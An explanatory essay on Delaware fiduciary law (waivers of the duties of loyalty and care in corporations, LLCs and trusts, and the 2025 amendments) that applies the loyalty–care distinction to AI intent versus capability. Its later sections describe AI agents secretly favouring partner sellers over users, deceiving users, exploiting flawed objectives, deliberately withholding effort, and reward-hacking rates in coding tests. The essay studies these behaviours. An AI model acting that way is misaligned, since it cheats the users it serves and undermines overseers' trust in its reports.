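Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute permits the charter clauses that became standard after *Van Gorkom*. As Laster (2023) explains in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, these clauses remove a director's liability for damages but leave the duty of care in place, so a court can still block a careless merger before it happens. The clauses protect officers, who run the company from day to day, less than directors. They stop shareholders from suing a careless officer directly, but the company can still sue her.

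Strictly speaking, a Delaware corporation cannot get rid of either duty. Its charter can limit or remove damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or intentional misconduct.

Since 2000, however, section 122(17) has let companies give up part of the duty of loyalty by renouncing their interest in particular business opportunities, or types of opportunity, before they arise. If the company whose manager bought land through a contact at a trade fair had renounced all opportunities to buy land, it could not have complained that she took one that belonged to it. An investor who backs several software firms might insist on a clause like this before joining their boards, because otherwise each firm might claim the deals he takes to the others. But the company has to specify what it is giving up, so it cannot let its directors take whatever they like.

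### Businesses without a duty of loyalty

Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* makes it state policy to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". The members of an LLC can eliminate the duties of loyalty and care altogether, and so can business partners. However, according to the law firm Morris James, they cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every contract and forbids arbitrary or unreasonable conduct that would deny the other side the benefits of the bargain.

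The implied covenant is a poor substitute for the duty of loyalty. It fills gaps that the parties did not foresee, and Delaware's Supreme Court calls it a "limited and extraordinary remedy", according to Business Law Today's *The 'Officious Bystander' and the Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing*. Suppose an LLC agreement removes the manager's fiduciary duties and lets her buy the company's building at a price set by an independent valuer. She can probably buy the building without disclosing that she knows the valuer's price is too low, but if she bribes the valuer, a court might well find that she broke an implied promise not to rig the valuation.

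Investors who have waived the duty of loyalty cannot use the implied covenant of good faith to restore it. Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Attempt to Disguise Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim* describes a case in which investors had waived a private equity firm's fiduciary duties and then accused it of coercion. The court dismissed their claim, reasoning that a fiduciary's good faith concerns how he treats his beneficiaries, while a contracting party's concerns the terms and purpose of the contract.

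LLCs are the best evidence here for the contract thesis. The implied covenant does not count against the thesis, since ordinary contracts contain the same covenant. Myron Steele, then Delaware's chief justice, went further and argued that courts should not read fiduciary duties into LLC agreements that do not mention them.

Kleinberger, in *Why Justice Cardozo Was Right, and Chief Justice Steele Is Wrong*, replied that Steele was imagining sophisticated parties who had bargained over their terms. Many LLCs are small local businesses whose owners cannot afford expert lawyers, and some investors must either accept the terms offered or not invest. Kleinberger also doubted that even good lawyers could draft a replacement for loyalty, because "devious people can smell a loophole a mile away". Sitkoff notes that Delaware's legislature has since made clear that fiduciary duties apply to LLCs, though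 the members can still remove them.

This is a reason to supply loyalty when an agreement is silent, and Easterbrook and Fischel would agree with it. Kleinberger also asks whether a contract could recreate disgorgement, which is more of a challenge. But the members could presumably agree that any profit the manager makes from her position belongs to the company.

### What a trust has to keep

Easterbrook and Fischel wrote in 1993 that in trust law "[a]ll rules are freely variable by contract in advance". Sitkoff says this is wrong. A trust can allow the trustee to buy trust property for himself, but he still breaches his duty of loyalty if he acts unfairly or in bad faith. The trust can also excuse him from paying for his mistakes, but not for breaches he commits in bad faith or with indifference to the beneficiaries' interests.

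In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), a trust document said that the trustees' decisions were "not subject to review by any court". Delaware's Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that if trustees have no enforceable obligations, there is no real trust, and whoever set it up has in effect given the trustees the property.

Delaware's trust statute comes closer to what Easterbrook and Fischel claimed. It allows a trust to eliminate almost any of the trustee's duties, as long as he remains liable for wilful misconduct. The statute defines this as intentional wrongdoing, which excludes recklessness. Laster finds it strange that traditional duties in Delaware are now strongest in its corporate law, since courts used to demand more of trustees than of directors.

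### Why compulsory rules can make economic sense

Compulsory rules trouble committed contractarians, but Sitkoff thinks economics can explain them. He gives two reasons.

One argument for compulsory rules is that they protect principals from terms they do not understand. Suppose 1,000 families sign trust documents that excuse the trustee from liability for bad faith. Ten have a good reason for the clause, which saves each of them $20,000 in fees. The other 990 do not understand it, and each can expect to lose $5,000 because of it. Banning the clause costs the ten families $200,000 but saves the others $4.95 million. If the principals were 1,000 investment funds with their own lawyers, most of them might have a good reason for the clause, and the ban could do more harm than good.

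The second reason is that outsiders need to know what kind of relationship they are dealing with. Suppose a man leaves a house to his brother "on trust" for his niece, but lets the brother do whatever he likes with it. A bank that has lent the brother money will want to know whether the brother owns the house outright. If every trustee has some duties that no document can remove, the bank knows that a house held on trust is not the brother's to enjoy. People who deal with corporations and LLCs need this protection less, because founders create these businesses by filing a public document. Sitkoff would therefore expect corporations and LLCs to have fewer compulsory rules than trusts.

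LLCs fit this prediction, but Delaware's other rules fit it less well. Corporations also file public documents, yet their charters cannot remove damages for disloyalty. Sitkoff can explain this by noting that many shareholders are unsophisticated and have no chance to negotiate. Delaware's trusts are harder to explain, because they need no public filing and their beneficiaries often have no say in the terms. Sitkoff's theory predicts the strongest compulsory rules for trusts, but a trust can excuse more misconduct than a charter can. He could reply that Delaware's trust statute goes too far, since he is explaining why a compulsory core makes sense, not defending every statute.

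His account poses a problem for the contract thesis. Compulsory rules may be what informed people would have agreed to if bargaining were costless, so the hypothetical version of the thesis can still hold. But the law also applies these rules to people who knowingly agreed to something else, and it is odd to call a rule a term of their contract when it overrides what they agreed to.

Contractarians can point out that contract law has compulsory rules too. According to Laster, Delaware courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that excuses someone from liability for deliberately harming the other side. That rule explains why no trustee can get permission to steal, but not all of the limits on company charters. A director may be liable for an unfair deal with her own firm even if she honestly thought the price was fair, and the charter cannot protect her from paying damages.

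### Agreeing to a conflict without abolishing loyalty

Opponents of the contract thesis can say that most of these waivers do not remove loyalty. A client who lets her lawyer act for a competitor has agreed to one conflict of interest, but she still expects him to do his best for her.

American agency law distinguishes consent to specific conduct from a general release from loyalty. Laster quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which a principal can consent to a specific act, or to acts of a specified type that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. To obtain her consent, the agent must disclose the material facts and deal fairly with her. A general release is unlikely to be enforceable because she cannot foresee all the ways the agent might exploit it.

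The parties can also narrow the fiduciary's job. Kershaw, in *Delaware's Fiduciary Imagination*, describes *Gay v. Gay* (1862), in which a Massachusetts court held that the administrator of an estate could buy a property for herself because she had no power to buy it for the estate. Her duty of loyalty extended only as far as her power, so she did not need anyone to excuse her from it.

A contractarian can explain the difference between specific and general consent economically. The client can estimate what one conflict will cost her and ask for a lower fee, but she cannot do this for every betrayal her lawyer might think of. If this were the whole explanation, though, a rich and well-advised client should be able to sign a general release, as the members of an LLC can.

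Laster gives another reason for the limit. He writes that a fiduciary relationship has a "nucleus of other-regarding loyalty" and is no longer fiduciary without it. On this view, LLC members who abolish the manager's duty of loyalty are replacing the fiduciary relationship with an ordinary contract rather than changing one of the relationship's terms.

This may be true, but it does not refute the contract thesis, because some terms are part of what makes an agreement the kind of agreement it is. An agreement that gives the tenant no right to use the property is not a lease, yet nobody concludes that a tenant's rights come from somewhere other than the agreement.

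The argument is better evidence that loyalty differs in kind from care. A trustee is still a trustee if the trust document excuses all his honest mistakes, but not if it lets him use the property entirely for himself. If loyalty were only a stricter version of care, we might expect removing either duty to affect the relationship in a similar way.

### A promise not to sue

Many Delaware lawyers thought nobody could waive a corporate director's duty of loyalty in advance, according to Delaware Business Court Insider (2023). *New Enterprise Associates* showed that shareholders can agree to something similar.

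Several venture capital funds had invested almost $39 million in Fugue, a company that made security software. By early 2021 it needed money and had failed to find a buyer. George Rich led a group that put in about $8 million, on the condition that the large investors sign a voting agreement. In that agreement, the investors promised to support any later sale that Rich's group and the board approved, if it met eight requirements, such as paying every holder of the same class of shares the same price. They also promised not to sue over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

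A possible buyer contacted the company that June. The funds alleged that after the two independent directors resigned, Rich and the other two remaining directors sold more shares to a group that included him, at the price he had paid when the company was desperate. The directors also granted themselves share options. The company later sold for $120 million. The funds sued, partly because the sale would end their right to sue on the company's behalf over the directors' earlier dealings.

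Laster held that the promise not to sue was valid. It covered a specific type of sale, and the funds were experienced investors who understood it. They could have blocked Rich's investment or put in the money themselves. Laster added that a broad promise never to sue for breach of fiduciary duty would be a "non-starter", and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable if it bound retail shareholders.

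The judge still refused to dismiss the case. The promise could not protect anyone who had harmed the funds intentionally, and the allegations suggested that the directors might have acted in bad faith to enrich themselves.

Both sides can find support in this decision. A contractarian can say that Laster enforced what informed people agreed to, and that the limit he set came from the general law on deliberate harm. Someone who thinks loyalty is special can say that he compared the promise to a principal's consent to a specific act, and would not have enforced a promise that abolished loyalty. But he let the funds give up some loyalty claims that a company charter cannot waive, partly because an agreement among shareholders binds only the people who sign it.

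### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In 1983, Delaware's Supreme Court said that the state had no "safe harbor" for directors with divided loyalties. The legislature has since created several by amending state law. The governor signed the amendments on 25 March 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

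The largest change concerns controlling shareholders who do business with their own companies. Under a 2024 decision, a controlling shareholder could avoid a court's inquiry into the deal's fairness only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, unless the deal takes the company private by buying out the other shareholders, which still requires both. A controlling shareholder who has neither approval can avoid liability only if the deal was fair.

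These rules weaken the enforcement of loyalty, but they do not let anyone waive it in advance. Someone without a conflict must still consider the particular deal after learning the material facts. This is close to ordinary consent, except that the approval can come from a committee of directors, who are themselves agents of the company. Under the Delaware Code, the committee must act in good faith and without gross negligence, so a conflicted shareholder's protection can depend on whether the committee was careful.

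The amendments also treat the two duties differently. Controlling shareholders no longer owe damages for carelessness, even without a charter provision exempting them, but they can still owe damages for disloyalty.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the amendments. He said the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for a wind-power asset in a $117 million deal. A committee had approved the deal, but the other shareholders had not voted on it. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the state's Supreme Court upheld the amendments without deciding whether the price was fair. It held that the legislature had changed how courts review fiduciary claims but had not taken away their power to hear them. It compared the change to the 1986 law on charter clauses, which also limited what courts could award.

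The amendments apply to deals that companies made before the law passed, unless someone had sued by 17 February 2025. Rutledge argued that this took away a right he already had. The court thought he probably had only an expectation that the law would stay the same.

The legislature changed the terms for existing shareholders without asking them, which is awkward for anyone who regards a company's fiduciary duties purely as a bargain between its investors and managers. A contractarian can answer that people who buy shares in a Delaware company know the state may change its rules, and that companies can move elsewhere if they dislike them. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented Delaware, says the legislature acted amid concerns that companies might leave. But controlling shareholders have great influence over where a company is incorporated, so a law that satisfies them may not be the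 one other shareholders would have chosen.

### Which failures people can excuse

The limits on waiver depend on the kind of breach, not the size of the loss. A charter can protect a director whose gross carelessness costs the company $1 billion, but not one who cheats it out of $20,000. This looks like strong evidence against the view that loyalty and care differ only in degree.

A defender of the thesis can reply that the two waivers would encourage different behavior. A director who no longer has to pay for honest mistakes gains little by making more of them, while one who no longer has to pay for self-dealing keeps whatever she takes. The second waiver could therefore cost shareholders far more in the long run, even if the first case to reach a court were small. Spamann's explanation of the charter clauses, that lawsuits over carelessness often cost more than they are worth, also doesn't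 require loyalty and care to differ in kind.

This is a good reply, but it depends on the difference between harming someone for gain and harming them by mistake. If the golfer, the overpaid manager and the manager who misread the forecast had all been directors, a charter clause could have protected only the last, because Delaware courts now treat a conscious disregard of one's responsibilities as bad faith. So corporate law groups shirking with self-dealing, as one would expect from Fischel and Bradley's argument, but treats honest incapacity differently.

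Delaware's trust statute defines wilful misconduct to cover malicious conduct and attempts to defraud or to gain an unconscionable advantage. A trustee who overpaid himself could easily meet that definition, but one who knowingly neglected the trust to play golf might not. A trust document might therefore be able to excuse some knowing neglect that a company charter cannot.

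## What each position implies for separating an AI's intent from its capability

A Delaware company can excuse its directors' honest mistakes in advance, but not their disloyalty. Many people who study AI draw a similar line between a system's aims and its abilities. Each legal position has implications for how cleanly aims and abilities separate, though most of these are inferences, because Fischel and Bradley, Lionel Smith and Miller developed their views for human fiduciaries.

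### Trying to do what someone wants

According to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. He called this "alignment" in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and used the more specific term "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). His example of a badly misaligned system was one that wants lots of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

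Capability is how well a system can achieve what it is trying to achieve. The paperclip system might have a great deal of it.

Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying his hardest. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect or be wrong about what his employer likes. He might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because alignment concerns his motives rather than his knowledge or ability.

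Suppose the assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to get her what she wanted and was only wrong about what that was. An aligned assistant would also consider asking her, and would weigh how much the choice matters to her against how annoying the question would be, though he might misjudge that too.

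This assistant is much like Millett's servant who loyally does his incompetent best. The law may still hold the servant liable for his mistakes, but Christiano leaves such mistakes out of his definition. He thinks a broader definition would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. These reasons are practical, like Scott's for leaving carelessness to the market, and one could accept them without thinking the two failures differ in kind. But some errors of knowledge may be as urgent as bad motives, since a powerful system that sincerely misunderstands what people value could do enormous damage.

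### Loyalty and care for AI systems

Nay (2023) is one of several legal scholars who have applied fiduciary duties directly to AI. In *Law Informs Code*, he suggests that the duty of care could describe an AI system's capability to do useful things for people, while the duty of loyalty concerns its "faithful pursuit of human ends". He compares the AI of the time to a stock index provider, which owes investors very little, and more advanced AI to a trustee who handles complicated private deals. He thinks fiduciary obligations should get stricter as systems improve.

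AI researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue that objective. In a footnote, Nay offers a different mapping, in which outer alignment could correspond to care and inner alignment to loyalty.

The two mappings can disagree about whether a system is loyal. Suppose a shop wants satisfied customers, so it trains a system to earn five-star reviews. The system becomes very good at this and starts offering customers refunds in return for reviews. The system is capable but disloyal under the mapping in Nay's main text, because it is not pursuing what the shop wanted. It is loyal under the mapping in his footnote, because it pursues the objective it was given, and the failure is one of care. Christiano's definition would count it as misaligned, because it is trying to get reviews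 rather than to do what the shop wants.

In this example, the developers seem to be the ones who lacked care. A company can produce a misaligned system by being careless, without being disloyal to anyone, just as Christiano's well-meaning assistant might build an unaligned AI. So developers' lack of skill can cause a failure of intent in their software.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking flights with little supervision. Human agents are disloyal mainly out of self-interest. In early 2025, Kolt found only "limited (though growing)" evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest. But he noted that they can deceive users, or use confidential information for purposes the users never requested, such as marketing. He concluded that AI agents do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that Millett described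 in *Mothew*, even if they have no self-interest.

In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the legal scholar Deven Desai distinguish an "errant tool problem" from an "agentic loyalty problem". A tool is errant if it exceeds the user's wishes, like the shopping bot that spent $31.43, including fees, on a dozen eggs. The loyalty problem arises when an agent serves the company that runs it at the user's expense. For example, a user might ask for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The user stays within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the software has gained nothing and may have no motive of its own.

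Riedl and Desai say that loyalty is "not synonymous with alignment". Developers generally train systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a shopping agent can seem to be all three while sending its user to the more expensive seller. But Christiano's definition of alignment covers this case because it defines alignment relative to a particular person or group, so the agent could be aligned with the company and misaligned with the user.

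### An AI system's objective as an incomplete contract

Kolt counts *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, among the most important earlier work on AI and agency problems. They compare the objective people give an AI system to an incomplete contract, and they want researchers to build AI that can fill the gaps in its objective much as law and culture fill many of the gaps in human contracts with implied terms.

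Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. Suppose the agent sells counterfeit handbags. The user never told it not to, because a human agent would have known she wouldn't want that. The system may have failed to realise that she would object, in which case it could still be aligned by Christiano's definition, or it may have realised and gone ahead anyway. Following an implied term takes both the ability to work out what the term is and the willingness to follow it, so the comparison with contracts shows how either could fail, but not whether the failures are of the same kind.

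Other parts of the contractarian account are harder to apply. Nay points out that contracts generally assume strategic parties who negotiate, whereas people and AI systems do not usually bargain over the system's objective. A contractarian can instead ask what the user and the company that supplies the system would have agreed to. Suppose a biased shopping agent is free but costs its user $100 a year in higher prices, while an unbiased one costs $150 a year. A user who knew this might choose the biased agent, and Easterbrook and Fischel would see no reason for a court to stop her. She could not make this comparison without knowing about the bias.

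Deterrence also has to work on the company. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that the law disciplines agents on the assumption that they want to avoid liability, and that software is not aware of penalties as people are. This undermines one reason for grouping shirking with self-dealing, as Spamann's model does, namely that penalties deter both. Legal penalties do not directly change an AI system's aims or abilities, but developers can try to change both through training. Treating a system's lack of ability differently from its bad aims therefore requires a reason that does not depend on how the system responds to punishment.

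### What a clean separation would mean

Someone who says that intent and capability separate cleanly could mean any of three things:

- **In definition:** we can say what a system is trying to do without saying how well it can do it.
- **In effect:** better intent improves the outcome by the same amount however capable the system is, and more capability improves it by the same amount whatever the system intends.
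- **In behaviour:** we can tell from what a system does whether its intent or its capability caused a failure.

Christiano's definition separates intent from capability, but it does not imply that their effects are independent or that anyone can tell them apart by watching the AI. A rectangle's length and width are also defined separately, yet an extra centimetre of length adds more area to a wide rectangle than to a narrow one. Nor can we tell from an area of 12 square centimetres whether the sides are 3 and 4 centimetres or 2 and 6.

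### Whether the definitions come apart

The degree thesis suggests measuring failure only by how far the result falls short of what the principal could have had. If one shopping agent costs its user $25 by overlooking a cheaper offer and another costs her $25 by ignoring it to please a partner, the shortfall is the same. A defender of the thesis can still distinguish the two agents, just as Fischel and Bradley could distinguish golf from overpayment, but would say the difference matters only if it affects the size of the losses or the cost of preventing them. The thesis therefore allows a definition of intent but gives intent no special importance.

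Theories that base loyalty on an agent's reasons fit Christiano's definition better, since they draw nearly the same distinction. But they apply to AI systems only if those systems have something like reasons. Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He warns against assuming that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible.

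We may not need a rich idea of reasons. If the shopping agent would switch to the cheaper seller as soon as the partnership ended, the partnership functions as its reason for choosing the more expensive one, whether or not the agent feels anything about it. This fits Galoob and Leib's view that loyalty depends partly on what an agent would do if circumstances changed. But a thermostat also responds to changes, and few people would call it loyal. Defenders of this approach would have to say what more a system needs to be loyal, and Galoob and Leib doubt that automated advisers can betray clients in the usual way.

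A system also needs some capability before it can have the relevant intent. Christiano says that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with a person, it may be meaningless to ask whether the assistant is aligned with her. Above that minimum, ability can improve while intent stays the same. It will still sometimes be hard to tell whether a failure is one of capability or intent. If a system never asks whether its user prefers apples or oranges, it may not realise that she would want it to ask, or it may realise and not bother. The same difficulty arose with the director who never learned to read her company's accounts.

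Miller's theory, which bases loyalty on authority, seems to avoid the question of motives. When a user lets an agent spend her money, the authority to spend it is still hers. An agent that uses this authority to benefit the company diverts something that belongs to her, while one that uses it to benefit her but gets a poor price uses it badly. Riedl and Desai describe loyalty in similar terms when they say that all the benefits of an agent's actions should go to the principal.

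This makes loyalty depend on whom the agent works for. In February 2025, OpenAI published rules requiring its models to put a platform's instructions before a developer's, and a developer's before a user's. In one example, a customer asks a shop's assistant for a competitor's product, and the assistant offers to talk about the shop's own products instead. Riedl and Desai note that this assistant represents the seller. If a platform offered users a shopping agent and secretly told it to favour certain sellers, the agent would be working partly for the platform.

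Miller's theory separates whose ends a power serves from how well someone uses it. This is close to separating intent from capability, but not identical. Under the theory, the same program, with the same aims and abilities, could be loyal in one job and disloyal in another.

Miller's theory is also harder to apply when nobody set out to benefit. Suppose an agent with access to its user's bank account buys her 10,000 boxes of paperclips. The company that runs the agent has no deal with the seller, and nobody asked for the purchase. The agent might be using her authority for an end that is not hers, or it might be trying to serve her and doing so absurdly badly. To tell which, we have to ask what it was trying to do. We can therefore apply the theory without asking about motives when an agent favours a partner company, but perhaps not when a system has developed strange aims of its own.

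### Why more ability can make things worse

Suppose a company lets an AI system handle its purchasing. The table uses invented figures to show how much the company might gain each year, in thousands of dollars, compared with having no system.

| | Able | Unable |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 40 |
| Misaligned | −60 | 20 |

The aligned but unable system tries to buy what the company needs but often pays too much. The misaligned system tries to send every order to one supplier, whatever the price. If it is unable, it often fails and buys from cheaper suppliers instead, so the company still gains a little. If it is able, it works out which orders nobody checks, and the company would be better off without it.

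More ability adds 60 if the system is aligned and subtracts 80 if it is not, so the effects of alignment and ability are not independent. A misaligned and unable system is worth 20. Alignment alone adds 20 to that, and ability alone subtracts 80. If these effects simply added up, an aligned and able system would be worth −40, but it is worth 100. The extra 140 comes from having alignment and ability together, so we cannot credit it to either one.

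This matters when the company has to decide whether to upgrade a system whose aims it is unsure about. If *p* is the chance that the system is aligned, then

expected gain from more ability = 60*p* − 80(1 − *p*) = 140*p* − 80

Ignoring the cost of the upgrade, the company does better on average with the more able system if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent, and with the less able one if *p* is below that.

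Real systems need not follow this pattern. A capable but misaligned system might behave well as long as it expected people to check, and a less capable one might do more damage by accident. But the pattern has some support beyond the invented figures. Kolt cites research which found that more capable agents often exploit flaws in the objective people give them, scoring higher on the measured target while doing worse on the real one.

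A defender of the degree thesis can rank the systems on one scale by their shortfalls from the best result, which are 60, 80 and 160. But the company cannot decide what to do from the ranking alone. Making the system more capable would eliminate a shortfall of 60 but double a shortfall of 80. So even someone who cares only about the size of losses has a reason to find out what a system is trying to do. He can accept this and keep the thesis by treating aims as one more fact that helps to predict losses.

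Both versions of the kind thesis explain why an agent's ability helps the principal when she is loyal and harms the principal when she is not. An agent with the wrong reasons uses her skill to pursue the wrong thing, and one who has taken over the principal's power can do more with it if she is skilled. But neither version implies that the principal can deal with loyalty and care separately. In the table, alignment is worth only 20 if the system is unable and 160 if it is able. This supports Nay's suggestion that obligations should become stricter as systems improve. It also fits Velasco's view that loyalty and care are parts of one duty, at least in the sense that the principal needs both.

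### Where shirking belongs

Fischel and Bradley's manager who plays golf does not appear in the table. She can do her job but withholds some of her effort. Suppose an able purchasing system likewise holds back, and the company gains 40 instead of 100. The result is the same as with the aligned but unable system, but more knowledge or skill would not help, because this system can already do better.

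This system is shirking, so it fails in intent, as a self-dealing system does, and not in capability. Fischel and Bradley's equivalence between shirking and self-dealing therefore does not cover lack of ability.

Fischel and Bradley classify shirking as a breach of care, so their use of "care" covers withheld effort, whereas Nay suggests that care corresponds to capability. Because the two arguments use the word differently, combining them does not show that a system's bad aims and its lack of ability differ only in degree. Neither Nay nor Fischel and Bradley claim that they do.

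Shirking is also a poor guide to how intent and capability combine. Suppose a system always gives its user 40 per cent of what it can do. If its ability doubles, so does the benefit to the user. More ability helps less than it would if the system tried its best, but it never does harm. The same is true in Holmström's equation, which adds ability to effort. A model of shirking managers could therefore make it seem that more ability is always good, and would leave out the system in the table that costs the company 60.

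An AI system might shirk if training taught it that a quick answer earns the same score as a thorough one, even though it does not get tired or enjoy leisure. A company might also limit the computing power the system spends on each user to save money. In that case the company would be withholding effort, and the system might be doing the best it could with the computing power it had.

### What a user can tell from behaviour

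If a user sets a limit of $450 and her agent spends $500, it has plainly exceeded its authority, though she may not know why. Desai and Riedl describe a less obvious failure. The agent buys a phonograph for $350, although another seller offers an identical one for $300. The company behind the agent might receive a commission, or the agent might prefer the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. One could add a third explanation, that the agent might have missed the cheaper offer. In all three cases, the user sees a phonograph that cost less than her limit.

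More purchases would help if she could also see the offers the agent passed over. Suppose it chooses the more expensive of two sellers 20 times, and that seller is the company's partner every time. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either seller, the chance of this would be about one in a million. But honest mistakes can favour one seller, because the agent may find the partner's website easier to read and overlook other sellers without preferring the partner. To rule this out, someone would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by ending the partnership and leaving the websites as they were. Developers can run experiments like this, but users rarely can.

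Desai and Riedl suggest that agents should explain their choices, ideally before doing anything the user cannot reverse. Suppose a user asks an agent to deliver an urgent document, and the agent plans to use a $150 courier when others charge $100 or $75. The agent could explain that it chose that courier because the user called the job urgent and set no price limit, and the user could then correct it. But Desai and Riedl warn that an explanation may not reflect how the system actually reached its decision. Similarly, when a lawyer gives a respectable reason for not looking for a witness, it may not be the real reason.

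A defender of the degree thesis may not mind if nobody can tell why the phonograph cost too much, since the user has lost $50 either way and the company can refund it. But the purchasing example shows the limits of this reply. A system can produce 40 because it means well but can't do better, or because it is holding back, and the company needs to know which before it pays for an upgrade.

On theories that base loyalty on an agent's reasons, loyalty is hard to prove. An AI can have a definite motive that its behaviour does not reveal, just as a rectangle has a definite length even if we know only its area. Ambiguous behaviour therefore does not show that intent and capability are the same thing, but it does mean that a user could have a right to a loyal agent and be unable to find out whether she has one.

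Miller's theory has an advantage here because much of the relevant evidence lies outside the system. An investigator can look for commissions, contracts with sellers and the company's instructions to the agent. If she finds an instruction to favour a partner, she does not need a theory of software intent. Kolt also mentions a possible presumption that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can justify how its actions helped the user. This resembles Cooter and Freedman's proposal that courts should infer disloyalty from appearances, and it would spare users from proving what happened inside the system.

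Records are less useful if nobody planned the bias. The agent that favoured the seller who opposed animal cruelty may have picked up its preference in training, and there may be no commission or secret instruction to find. The investigator would then have to study how the system behaves under different conditions, or examine its internal workings.

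## What tests of AI systems show about telling the two apart

Researchers have tested AI systems both by observing their behaviour and by examining their internals. Most of the results concern whether intent and capability separate in behaviour, and fewer concern whether they separate in definition or effect.

### Sorting errors by how consistent they are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Then

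error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence score of 0 means the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose an office needs 100 boxes of paper a month and tries three purchasing agents. The first always orders 90. The second orders 90 in half the months and 110 in the others, and the third alternates between 86 and 98.

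| Monthly orders | Average order | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 86 or 98 | 92 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |

The three agents have the same total error, but they need different remedies. If the office could ask the second agent many times and average the answers, it would get close to 100 boxes, but averaging would not help with the first agent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions, where averaging more answers reduced the variance but did not change the bias.

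They also tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice exams, software bugs to fix and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors became. The fact that harder questions take longer doesn't seem to fully explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers were still much more inconsistent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

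Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

One experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closer to separating aims from ability. They trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, so they knew the exact objective. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers think this suggests that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

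They predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They are extrapolating a long way, because the commercial models they tested date from 2025 and much stronger ones now exist.

### Why a consistent error may be an honest one

The study links bias to misalignment, but when the agent always orders 90 boxes, the problem could be its intent or its capability. It might be keeping orders down to favour a rival supplier, or it might be working from an old staff list, and its bias would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer in every exam, however hard it is trying to get the answer right.

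Inconsistent errors can also come from a bad aim. The misaligned but unable purchasing system in the previous section tried to send every order to one supplier and often failed, so its results would vary a good deal. The method shows how regular a failure is, which helps in choosing a remedy, but not what caused it. It is therefore only a partial test of whether aims and ability can be distinguished in behaviour.

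Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into parts that correspond to inner and outer alignment. Failures of outer alignment, like that of the shop that rewarded five-star reviews, come from a flawed training objective. The researchers believe the objectives in their own tasks had almost no such flaws. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the bias it causes will come to dominate as models improve, because better models will pursue the wrong objective more accurately. Their results can't show how common badly specified objectives are.

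### How often agents cheat

Another approach is to give an agent an ordinary task and see whether it cheats. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test for coding agents, describes it as optimising a reward at the expense of what the designer intended.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results. The table shows some of them.

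| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

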